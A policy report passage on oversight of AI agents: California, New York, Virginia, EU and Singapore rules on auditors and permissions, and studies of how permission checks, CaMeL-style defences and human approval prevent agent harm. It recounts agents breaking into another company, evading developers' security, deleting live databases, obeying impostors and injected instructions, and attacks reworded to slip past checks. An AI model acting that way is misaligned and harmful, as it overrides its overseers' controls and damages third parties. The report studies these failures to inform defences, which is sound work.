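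No single company can quietly delete a competitor's entry, since many computers keep copies of the blockchain and agree on changes. But anyone who pays the transaction fee can register, so an entry shows only that an identity exists. An operator can create a hundred agents and have them give each other good reviews. The blockchain preserves false reports along with true ones, and the standard leaves readers to decide which reviewers and validators to believe.

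*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the same limit for oracles, the services that bring outside facts onto a blockchain. An oracle can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. Northmill would likewise have to trust someone's report that agent B is safe, and it could still turn the agent away without recording a reason.

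## The case for public requirements, and what the rules now say

Portline can leave agent B uncertified, and Northmill can ignore a certificate if agent B has one. Supporters of public requirements think only the law can make companies take part, because the people an agent harms often have no contract with anyone who controls it. But so far, legislators have mostly written rules for AI models and their auditors, and have left agents' permissions to the companies that run the agents.

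### When somebody else pays

Like a certifier, an operator has too little incentive to prevent harm when it bears only part of the loss. Suppose a €60,000 control would cut the yearly chance that an operator's agents break into another business from 3% to 1%, and that a break-in would do €5 million of damage. The control prevents €100,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But if the operator expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, the control saves it just €10,000 a year, and the operator makes more money without it.

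The argument for public rules is strongest for victims who, unlike customers, had no chance to demand the control in a contract. Hugging Face had no such chance before OpenAI's tests, and neither did the Philadelphia police before Claude sent its false tip. The police could refuse all tips from software, but a tip form is useful only if strangers can fill it in. The argument is weaker for a bank, which can already turn outside agents away at its own servers.

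Legislators usually describe the problem as a conflict of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's new laws, said the state can't expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called for legal liability for harm that AI causes and mandatory outside audits in its 2023 brief *Policymaking in the Pause*.

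Liability alone could in principle be enough, since an operator that had to pay the whole €5 million would buy the control. California is also trying liability. In November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But a lawsuit requires evidence of who did what, and many small harms never reach court. Duties to keep records and report incidents would make lawsuits easier and would also be safeguards in themselves.

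Some of the companies that would be regulated now want rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, hosting companies, businesses that deploy AI and users to secure the systems they control. A common rule helps careful companies because their competitors must also spend money on security. But the proposal would leave each party in charge of its own systems, so it supports requiring controls more than it supports requiring that an outsider run them.

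### The objections

The US administration's main objection is that regulation would slow American companies while they compete with China. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In December 2025 he had signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that companies would otherwise face fifty different sets of rules. The Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) said the order threatened laws protecting children and older people, and rules for advanced models.

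One national rule would be simpler than fifty, but there isn't one yet, and the president could veto a federal bill. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House after the 2026 elections. Ending a filibuster takes 60 Senate votes, which Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin considers very hard to get without weakening the bill. Measures with support in both parties, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting, have better prospects.

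Meanwhile, OpenAI has voluntarily agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House accord that technology leaders signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to some of the internal resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

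No American law described below currently guarantees an outside assessor that much access. But OpenAI signed the agreements under heavy political pressure, after the break-in and in the same week as Bonta's lawsuit, so the agreements are weak evidence of what companies would do without the threat of regulation. OpenAI also selected the assessors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

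Business groups mainly object to making safety checks compulsory before anyone knows how to do them well. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of the state's auditor law "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging an auditor's work. Bennett argued that a registry without such standards would lead to uneven audits and distrust. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for large software companies, has also resisted compulsory outside audits and prefers that companies assess their own high-risk systems.

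Bennett's worry is reasonable, since TRUSTe's privacy seals show that official-looking approval can make a careless business seem trustworthy. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which give the public confidence in a company's accounts. The comparison helps both sides, because accountants do give outsiders a reason to trust the figures, but they work from detailed standards that AI auditors mostly lack.

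### What California already required

The state's older law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation.

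A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. It mostly covers events that kill or injure someone, or that amount to a catastrophe, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. (National Law Review also lists cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, and some of what the agents did might count.)

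Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework and checks its own compliance. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and build a way to shut down their models.

### SB 813 and voluntary verification

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI. The first, SB 813, creates independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the state's Government Operations Agency selects for their expertise in assessing AI risks. The Senate approved the final version 37 to 0.

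An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests and measurements it plans to use. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether the applicant employs people with enough technical skill, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of the assessed company's control. The IVO may charge that company a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons including misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

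SB 813 expressly creates no duty to undergo an audit before developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. The office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The law also gives an IVO no right to enter a company that hasn't invited it.

Companies do have one incentive to commission an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may count such an audit in the company's favour, though the exact meaning is unclear. The provision could also discourage audits, because a company that expects an embarrassing report may decide it is safer not to commission one.

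In this report's example, SB 813 would let Portline hire an IVO to assess agent B, and Northmill could make the assessment a condition of doing business. If neither company wants an assessment, SB 813 would change nothing between them.

### AB 1405 and the auditors

The second law, AB 1405, applies to auditors instead of AI companies. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state. An audit is covered if it examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A private test of whether agent B resists prompt injection, done only to reassure customers, would probably not be covered.

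CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the rules on independence. A registered auditor has to follow these four, among others:

- It can't take an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. An ordinary fee for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- It can't evaluate its own work, including any control that it played a material part in designing, building or running.
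- The people doing the audit can't look for or accept a job with the audited company while they are working on it.
- It can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the matter under audit.

The rule against evaluating one's own work would affect a business like AIUC, which helps applicants fix weaknesses and then tests the result. If AIUC designed a safeguard for Portline, it couldn't also conduct a covered audit of that safeguard. It could still leave the audit to a separate firm such as Schellman, as it does now.

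An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. In the final law, the restriction on jobs applies only during the audit, so an auditor can start job talks as soon as it ends. An auditor who hopes to be hired therefore has a reason to be lenient during the audit.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This spares accounting firms from following two overlapping sets of rules, but it relies on a code that the profession wrote mainly for financial accounts.

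An audit report must state the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any important evidence or systems the auditor couldn't examine. Listing those gaps would help a reader spot a shallow audit. But under the law, the report goes to the audited company, not to the public or the company's customers. Northmill would still have to ask Portline for a copy, and Portline could refuse.

If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem. The registry's web page must make clear that registration isn't a state endorsement. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor that supported both bills, called them complementary.

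In the terms used earlier, both laws require organisational independence but not full financial independence. A client can't own or manage its auditor, or pay it more for a favourable result, but the auditor can still have a financial interest in being rehired the next year.

### The executive order

Nine days after signing the laws, California Governor Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites agents that had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It moves the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the opening of the auditor registry from 2029 to 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

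The order also told the Government Operations Agency to study four possible changes to the law:

- placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large frontier developers to carry out regular audits
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking on an ongoing basis that it works
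- making developers report a range of incidents in which they lose control of a model

The order called only for an assessment of whether the changes were feasible and likely to work. It did not make any of them law. Two of them, outside audits and a shutdown capability, resemble parts of SB 1047.

### The November plan

The agency responded with an 85-page report, dated 16 November, that went beyond the questions in the order. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

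IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical competence. They would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. METR's investigators at OpenAI, by contrast, had to let the company redact anything that wasn't already public.

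The report also suggests that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer choose their own. This addresses the soft pressure that Saurous described, and does so better than any rule about fees, because an auditor that expects its next job from the state has little to gain by pleasing the company it audits. The company might still pay the bill, but it could no longer switch to another auditor. Officials would need enough expertise to match auditors with models, and both auditors and AI companies would lobby them.

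The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and developers would have to report losses of control like the one at OpenAI. A faster report could help a victim that hasn't noticed the intrusion. It would have helped Hugging Face less in July, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did.

The most drastic proposal would let state officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. Afterwards, the state's emergency services office would investigate.

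Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that an emergency shutdown power is easy to write into law and much harder to use. Using it requires knowing what evidence justifies an order, who may give it and whether the shutdown procedure works. A shutdown would also stop every legitimate agent that runs on the model, including any that banks use for lending or fraud checks. If the model's weights are public, an order to the developer would not stop copies running elsewhere.

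The plan concentrates on catastrophic risk. A forged invoice that tricks an agent into paying the wrong supplier falls far short of that, as does the false tip in Philadelphia. The plan argues that a system of qualified auditors, once it exists, would make it easier to test models for other kinds of harm. That may be true of testing, but a shutdown order would not help with a bad payment.

Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar welcomed the plan's attention to independent evaluation. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, promised to work with the legislature on incident reports and shutdown powers. The proposals are not yet binding, because California's legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return on 7 December 2026.

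### New York and Virginia

New York also has a law on frontier developers similar to SB 53. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would add the compulsory audit that California's laws leave out. Every year, a large frontier developer would have to hire an outside verifier to report on whether it had followed its own safety framework. The verifier would also check whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk were consistent with the findings.

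The bill covers access in more detail than SB 813 does. The developer would have to hand over unredacted documents and anything else the verifier reasonably needed. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days, and the attorney general could inspect the full report. Failing to comply could cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

Until 2029 the developer could pick any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 2029 it would have to choose a state-accredited one. The state could also bar a verifier's staff from joining a frontier developer for a time after they leave. California dropped a similar restriction from its law.

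The bill's weakness is that the verifier holds the developer to a framework the developer wrote, and a vague promise is easier to keep than a precise one. The verifier can say where the framework needs more detail, but the bill doesn't let it substitute a better rule. If the framework doesn't cover the credentials agents may use, the yearly report may not cover them either.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), introduced that January, would have a state agency license IVOs. Each applicant would have to define the risks it wants to verify, the level of risk it considers acceptable and the measurements that would show whether a system stays within that level. The licence would cover only the risks for which the agency found the applicant's plan adequate.

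Virginia's bill comes closer than California's laws to the certificate that Northmill needs. It covers applications as well as models, and businesses that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. The IVO must keep monitoring a system after approving it, and its plan must address risks from later modifications, such as an agent gaining an email tool the month after its assessment. The IVO must withdraw its approval if the company stops cooperating or fails to make a required correction.

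The bill is also unusually hard on the IVO. The state would have to revoke the IVO's licence if a system the IVO had verified caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, although the state could first let the IVO correct the problem. The threat of losing its future business would counter an issuer's usual reason to be lenient, but it might also make the IVO too cautious. If one serious failure among a thousand approved agents can end its business, a sensible IVO may refuse to assess risky agents, including those that most need assessment.

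An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry as a whole, not just of the company it was assessing. The bill leaves the details to regulations on funding and board membership. As introduced, it doesn't require any developer or deployer to seek verification.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act binds companies directly, but it has no separate rules for agents. Its strictest ordinary requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their use. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness is likely to qualify, but one that books freight or pays suppliers normally doesn't, even if it can move large sums of money.

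A high-risk system must automatically record events while it operates. The companies that provide and deploy the system must keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. The logs should help people trace what happened when something goes wrong. The Act doesn't require the chained fingerprints of aiAuthZ or a copy that the operator can't edit, so a dishonest operator could formally comply and still tamper with the logs.

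Providers must also design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them properly. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act specifically warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The overseers can be the deployer's own employees, and for most systems the Act doesn't require them to approve each action in advance. An employee who watches fifty agents on a screen might formally satisfy the rule, though a regulator could ask whether that person could really intervene.

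Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the high-risk list, including hiring and credit, the provider does this itself. It examines its own quality controls and technical documents, then signs a declaration. No outsider has to review the system before it is sold, although public authorities can investigate later.

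Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception on that list. Providers can assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied recognised European standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, which is an assessor approved by a national authority that must be independent of the provider. AI in products such as medical devices follows those products' own approval process, which often involves a notified body too.

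A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. For agents, it is hard to tell whether a new tool or a new underlying model counts as substantial, and a private certifier has the same problem with its build hash.

European legislators have delayed these duties. The amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review reported that month. It moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until 2 December 2027, a company that uses an agent to screen applicants in Europe has no duty under the high-risk rules to keep the logs.

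Separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Those duties concern the model, so they don't specify which accounts or databases an agent built on it may use.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and its access to outside systems before it starts work, to limit risk. It also recommends deciding in advance which actions a person must approve, particularly those that would be hard to undo.

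The framework also advises testing agents before release, monitoring them afterwards and telling users enough to use them responsibly. It warns that people may approve requests out of habit, much as users do with Claude's permission prompts. Its recommendations come closer to the supplier-payment rules than anything in the American laws does, but they are voluntary. The organisation deploying the agent still sets the limits, chooses the checkpoints and employs the people who approve the actions.

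### How the instruments compare

The rules differ in what they make compulsory as well as in whom they cover.

| Instrument | Does it bind anyone? | Models or agents' actions? | Independence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, frontier developers | Models | None; developers apply their own frameworks |
| California SB 813 | Only auditors that seek IVO status | Models and systems, if a company asks for an assessment | Organisational; fees can't depend on results |
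| California AB 1405 | Yes, auditors; unregistered audits become illegal in 2029 | Controls that state law requires | Organisational; the audited company can pay |
| California's November 2026 plan | No, it needs legislation | Mainly models | Organisational; close to financial if the state assigns auditors |
| New York S. 10373, as introduced | It would bind large frontier developers | Models and developers' frameworks | Organisational, with no financial stake between developer and verifier |
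| Virginia SB 384, as introduced | It would bind IVOs, but nobody has to hire one | Models and applications, which could include agents | Organisational, including independence from the AI industry |
| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | Models and developers' safety controls | Organisational; OpenAI chose its own assessors |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Systems, according to their use | Usually none; a notified body for some systems |
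| Singapore's framework | No | Agents' actions | None beyond the organisation running the agent |

None of these instruments gives an outside body the power to decide permissions at run time. California's proposed shutdown power comes closest, because a state official could overrule a developer while a model was running. But using that power would stop the model for everyone, and Northmill would still have to decide for itself whether agent B may have the address for order 4417.

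## How much harm permission rules can prevent

A server can check an agent's request against a rule, but it can't check why the agent made the request. Northmill's database can confirm that agent B may have the address for order 4417, but not that agent B will use it only to deliver a table. An outside authority could therefore prevent most harm if harm usually comes from requests that no sensible rule would allow, but much less if it usually comes from permitted requests.

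### The eleven cases in Agents of Chaos

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, a shared chat server, permanent storage and unrestricted use of a command line. Each agent had an owner. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, mostly while acting as strangers with no authority over them. The team wrote up 11 cases, which Kodathala, who built the aiAuthZ gateway, sorted by the kind of rule that could have stopped them:

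| Case | What happened | Kodathala's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret | Out of scope |
| 2 | Agents ran commands and released email records for strangers | Authorization |
| 3 | An agent refused to give out a Social Security number, then released the whole email containing it | Authorization |
| 4 | Two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days | Rate limit |
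| 5 | Ten large emails overwhelmed an agent's mail server | Rate limit |
| 6 | A model's provider cut off answers on political topics | Out of scope |
| 7 | A researcher used guilt to make an agent delete memories and agree to leave the chat server | Authorization |
| 8 | A stranger copied the owner's display name and had the agent delete its files | Authorization |
| 9 | One agent taught another to download research papers | Authorization |
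| 10 | A stranger edited a rulebook the agent followed, and the agent tried to shut down other agents | Authorization |
| 11 | A stranger posing as the owner had an agent email false accusations to its contacts | Authorization |

By this count, rules about identity and permission cover seven cases and limits on usage cover two. Kodathala has an interest in a high count, and two of its labels don't fit the study well. In case 1, a stranger asked for the reset and the owner learned of it afterwards, but Kodathala treats it as an owner doing something destructive that owners are allowed to do. A rule that let only the owner change email settings would have stopped the reset. Case 9 was mostly harmless cooperation, so there was little harm for a rule to prevent.

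With both labels corrected, rules could have prevented or reduced nine of the ten failures. Case 5 belongs under "reduced" because a limit on the agent's own calls doesn't stop strangers from sending it large attachments. In Case 8, the agent caught the impostor in the original channel by checking the account's permanent ID, but accepted the same person in a new private channel based on the display name. A rule requiring the ID check in every channel could have caught the impostor there too.

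The share is high mostly because of how the experiment was designed. The agents had no restrictions on their tools, and Shapira and colleagues deliberately gave them orders without the authority to do so. They wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do.

They also divide the failures differently, by whether better engineering could fix them. Like David C, they doubt that better engineering can fix prompt injection, even with an authentication check.

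### Harm without an attacker

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected reports of agent incidents and found 199 suitable for study. In 89 of these, researchers demonstrated an attack on a real product, nearly always by playing the attacker. Another 72 caused harm in ordinary use. Of those 72, only ten involved an attacker and only two were prompt injections.

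In the other 62 incidents, an identity check would usually have passed, because a genuine user had set the task. The two most common causes among all 72 were acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient (23 incidents), and taking a drastic step that a human process would have limited or sent for confirmation (21). Ordinary permission rules might have addressed these 44 incidents, or 61% of the total. This estimate is rough because language models assigned the causes from public reports, though an author checked a random sample of 30 and agreed with every label.

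In ten more incidents, agents went beyond their task. Network limits could have stopped some of these. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 incidents and found that in 19 of them, an environment meant to be isolated had open access to the outside.

Two of the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt show where permission rules work and where they don't. In one, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In the rebuilt version, the agent's tests share a database with the live site, and current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs. They wiped none in 15 runs with a separate test database. A credential that can't write to live data would give the same protection.

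The other user asked an agent to reorganise a folder of iCloud documents. Some of the files were empty placeholders for documents stored online. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals, which destroyed the documents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents both repeated the mistake in all three of their runs. A rule against deleting files in that folder would have prevented the loss, but it would also have stopped the agent from doing the job.

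Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and tested defences on about half of them. With checks on tool calls, such as lists of permitted destinations, narrow credentials and spending caps, agents built on five models caused harm in 26 of 730 runs (3.6%). The team then changed the form of some harmful actions to get around the checks, and the agents caused harm in 98 of 352 runs (28%). The second set of runs covers fewer incidents, so the comparison is rough, but a rule that matches the wording of an action clearly protects less than the 3.6% rate suggests.

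How much harm a permission rule prevents can depend heavily on how it identifies an approved tool. In one pair of tests, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 runs when the system recognised approved tools by name, but in none of 16 runs when it compared a hash of the tool's description at every call.

Unenforced rules prevented much less harm. On the incidents that each model repeated most often, models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs when the user's message restated the rule. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence helped more. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, though another model still did so in 62%. Some harm therefore comes from agents not knowing what an action will do, and better information can prevent part of it without removing any permissions.

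### When every request is allowed

A correct rule, correctly enforced, can still allow an action with a bad purpose. Suppose a Northmill manager has a friend at a registered supplier and tells the purchasing agent to pay the friend's firm €4,000 for timber that will never arrive. The server allows the payment because the manager is a genuine user, the account is on the register and the amount is under the €5,000 limit.

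Making the agent state a purpose would add little, because "timber for March" is as easy to write for a false invoice as for a real one. Requiring a matching order and a delivery record would help more, because the manager would have to fake those too. But some requests leave no such records. If the real owner in case 11 had asked the agent to email the false accusations, the owner would have passed the identity check, and owners are normally allowed to write to their own contacts.

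Actions that are each permitted can also add up to harm. Kodathala acknowledges this limitation and notes that other systems that check each action in advance share it. Northmill's policy would send a €19,600 payment to one supplier to a human for review because it exceeds €5,000. Split into four payments of €4,900, the same amount would go through without review, because each payment is under the single-payment limit and the total is under the daily limit of €20,000. Someone who repeats this every working day can move €98,000 in a week.

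A running total for each account would catch it. Let a be the new payment and sᵣ the amount already paid to account r during some period. The added rule is:

If sᵣ + a > €5,000, send the payment to a human.

The first €4,900 passes. The second would bring the total to €9,800, so it goes to a human, as do the third and fourth. The length of the period determines what the rule misses and what it delays:

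| Period for the total | Four payments in one day | One payment a day for four days | Honest work that now waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such rule | All pass | All pass | None |
| One day | Three go to a human | All pass | A supplier's second invoice that day, if €3,000 and €2,500 fall due together |
| Seven days | Three go to a human | Three go to a human | Part of the bill from any supplier owed more than €5,000 a week |

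Northmill could exempt its largest suppliers from the seven-day rule, but a dishonest manager would then choose one of them. The manager could also get around the rule by splitting the money among four friendly suppliers, because each account has its own total.

Two banks that don't share their totals could together let Northmill pay out twice its daily limit, just as two copies of a gateway could. An outside authority covering both banks could keep one total. But it would then hold a record of everything Northmill buys, and opponents of central gatekeepers object to that kind of concentration.

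### What strict rules cost

CaMeL, a design from 2025, addresses steps that are each permitted but together leak data. One language model turns the user's request into a program before reading any outside text, so instructions hidden in an email can't add steps to the program. Separate software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. It can block the agent from sending a salary to an outside address, even if the agent is allowed to read salaries and send email.

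CaMeL restricts what an agent can do, because the model has to write code for handling a tool's results before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that agents using CaMeL needed a full description of every tool's output to complete a reasonable share of tasks. A company can write these descriptions once for its own databases, but describing web pages that change without notice would be much harder.

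*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a similar defence, DRIFT, on more recent models. In five of the results for these two defences, fewer than 3% of attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 26% to 60% of ordinary tasks. Some of these failures come from the models, so the figures overstate how many tasks the rules stop agents from completing.

Wang and colleagues got more encouraging results. Defences that tracked data in this way allowed no harm in 141 runs, and allowed harm in only 3 of the 62 runs where the team tried to get around them. The team compared task completion only for GPT-5.6 Luna, which still finished most tasks.

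*Progent* (2025) instead uses rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. A developer writes general rules, and a language model can add narrower ones for each request and revise them as the agent works. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that these rules cover tool calls but not harmful text the agent writes. It also warns that an injected instruction in a tool's result could lead the model to loosen the rules. A company can avoid this risk by writing every rule by hand, but the people writing them can also make mistakes.

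*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how often narrow permissions interfere with tasks. The experiment used 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission. After training on 500 of the tasks, a small language model read the descriptions of the other 100 and predicted which permissions each task needed.

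Limits based on the employee's department removed 28% of the exposure created by giving every agent every permission, with riskier permissions counting for more. Adding the small trained model's predictions raised this to 84%, but 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, given a few examples instead of training, cut that to 11%, but it granted unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

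Noyan decided in advance that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and neither model met that target. In a company whose agents handle 200 tasks a day, their error rates would leave 42 or 22 tasks a day, depending on the model, waiting for someone to grant a missing permission.

Noyan also tested bans on dangerous combinations of permissions, which can prevent harm that builds up across several tools. Without the predictions, the bans removed only 12% to 14% of the exposure in three departments and blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that such bans should cover finer-grained permissions and apply while the agent works. A ban set in advance blocks an employee who needs both customer records and email, even if they would never put customer details in a message.

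### Authority that changes with the evidence

A fixed limit may be too strict for an agent with a good record and too loose for one that has begun to misbehave. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes limits that change with the evidence. The principal first sets a ceiling that the agent's authority can never exceed. The system then selects the evidence, e, that is both valid at time t and applicable to current conditions, X:

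E* = {e : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X)}

The system uses this evidence to determine which claims about the agent still hold, and a policy sets the agent's current authority based on those claims. That authority can shrink and then grow back, up to the ceiling.

Evidence, like a certificate, can still be valid when it no longer applies. If Northmill switches its purchasing agent to a new model, the policy might cut the €5,000 limit to €1,000 until somebody repeats the tests. Conditions outside the agent can matter too. In Shajari's example, a trading agent tested in calm markets may lose permission to trade without approval when prices become erratic.

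Every change in authority advances a counter called the epoch. If the system approves an order in epoch 41 and the agent's authority shrinks while the order is queued, the counter moves to 42. The server then rejects the old approval, and the agent has to apply again.

Agents are bad at adjusting to changes in their permissions on their own. *CoSec* (2026) classified 795 security failures that followed such a change. In 29.9% of them the agent continued its earlier work as if nothing had changed, and in 19.4% it kept using a permission it had lost.

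Monitoring such as AEGIS could supply a record of an agent's conduct, but a person still has to write the policy that uses the record to set the agent's limit. For example, they have to decide whether to halve the limit after one strange payment request or after three. An attacker could also provoke false alarms to get a competitor's agent restricted, or let an agent behave well for months to earn a higher limit. The ceiling caps the damage from the second attack but doesn't prevent the first.

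Shajari tested the design only in a simulated trading system, where the design reduced and restored authority and rejected outdated orders as intended. The tests don't show how much real harm it would prevent, and Shajari doesn't claim they do.

### Asking a human

Most of these designs send doubtful requests to a person. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, user confirmation prevented all harm in 135 runs. But the user was simulated, approved only actions that the task called for, and didn't get tired or rush as a real user can. Even with this ideal reviewer, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence.

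Evidence about real reviewers is much weaker. Anthropic and NIST both warn that people stop paying attention to frequent requests, but the warnings don't show how many bad requests get through.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public reports, including 336 in which an agent built on generative AI took the action. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records where a person had to approve the agent's actions and in 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. This difference alone may not show how much harm permission rules can prevent.

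The difference doesn't show that approval works, because 23 of the 25 records with human approval were researchers' demonstrations or reports of security flaws, which rarely harm anyone. The other two involved real harm.

Approval also fails if the request goes to the wrong person. Before the agent in case 1 wiped its email setup, it asked for confirmation and got it, but from the stranger who wanted the email deleted. The server therefore has to send the request to the owner by a route that the agent can't choose.

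If reviewers become careless as requests increase, a stricter limit can make a company less safe. Suppose payments above €5,000 go to a reviewer, and these include 60% of bad payments. The reviewer has few payments to check and catches 90% of the bad ones, so the company stops 54% of all bad payments. Lowering the limit to €50 might send 95% of bad payments to the reviewer, but if the extra work cuts the catch rate to 50%, the company stops only 47.5%. To choose the right limit, a company needs to know how the catch rate changes with the workload.

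### What would settle the question

More incident reports won't provide that number. Kumar and colleagues explain that public records don't include how many tasks went well, and that companies seldom report when a control worked. For 390 of their 487 records, the sources contain no information about how any control performed.

A better test would assign similar tasks at random to three groups of agents running the same model. The first group would have only the model developer's safeguards. The second would also have permission rules run by the operator. The third would have the same safeguards and rules, but an outside authority would run the rules and the operator couldn't overrule it. Researchers would measure the harm, the unfinished tasks and the hours people spent on approvals. Comparing the first two groups would show what the rules achieve, and comparing the last two would show what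 outside control adds.

A test of permission rules should include attackers who know the rules, because checks that look strong against a fixed attack can fail against a slightly altered one. It should also measure how well reviewers catch harmful requests, by mixing some into their ordinary work and varying the total number of requests from perhaps five a day to several hundred.

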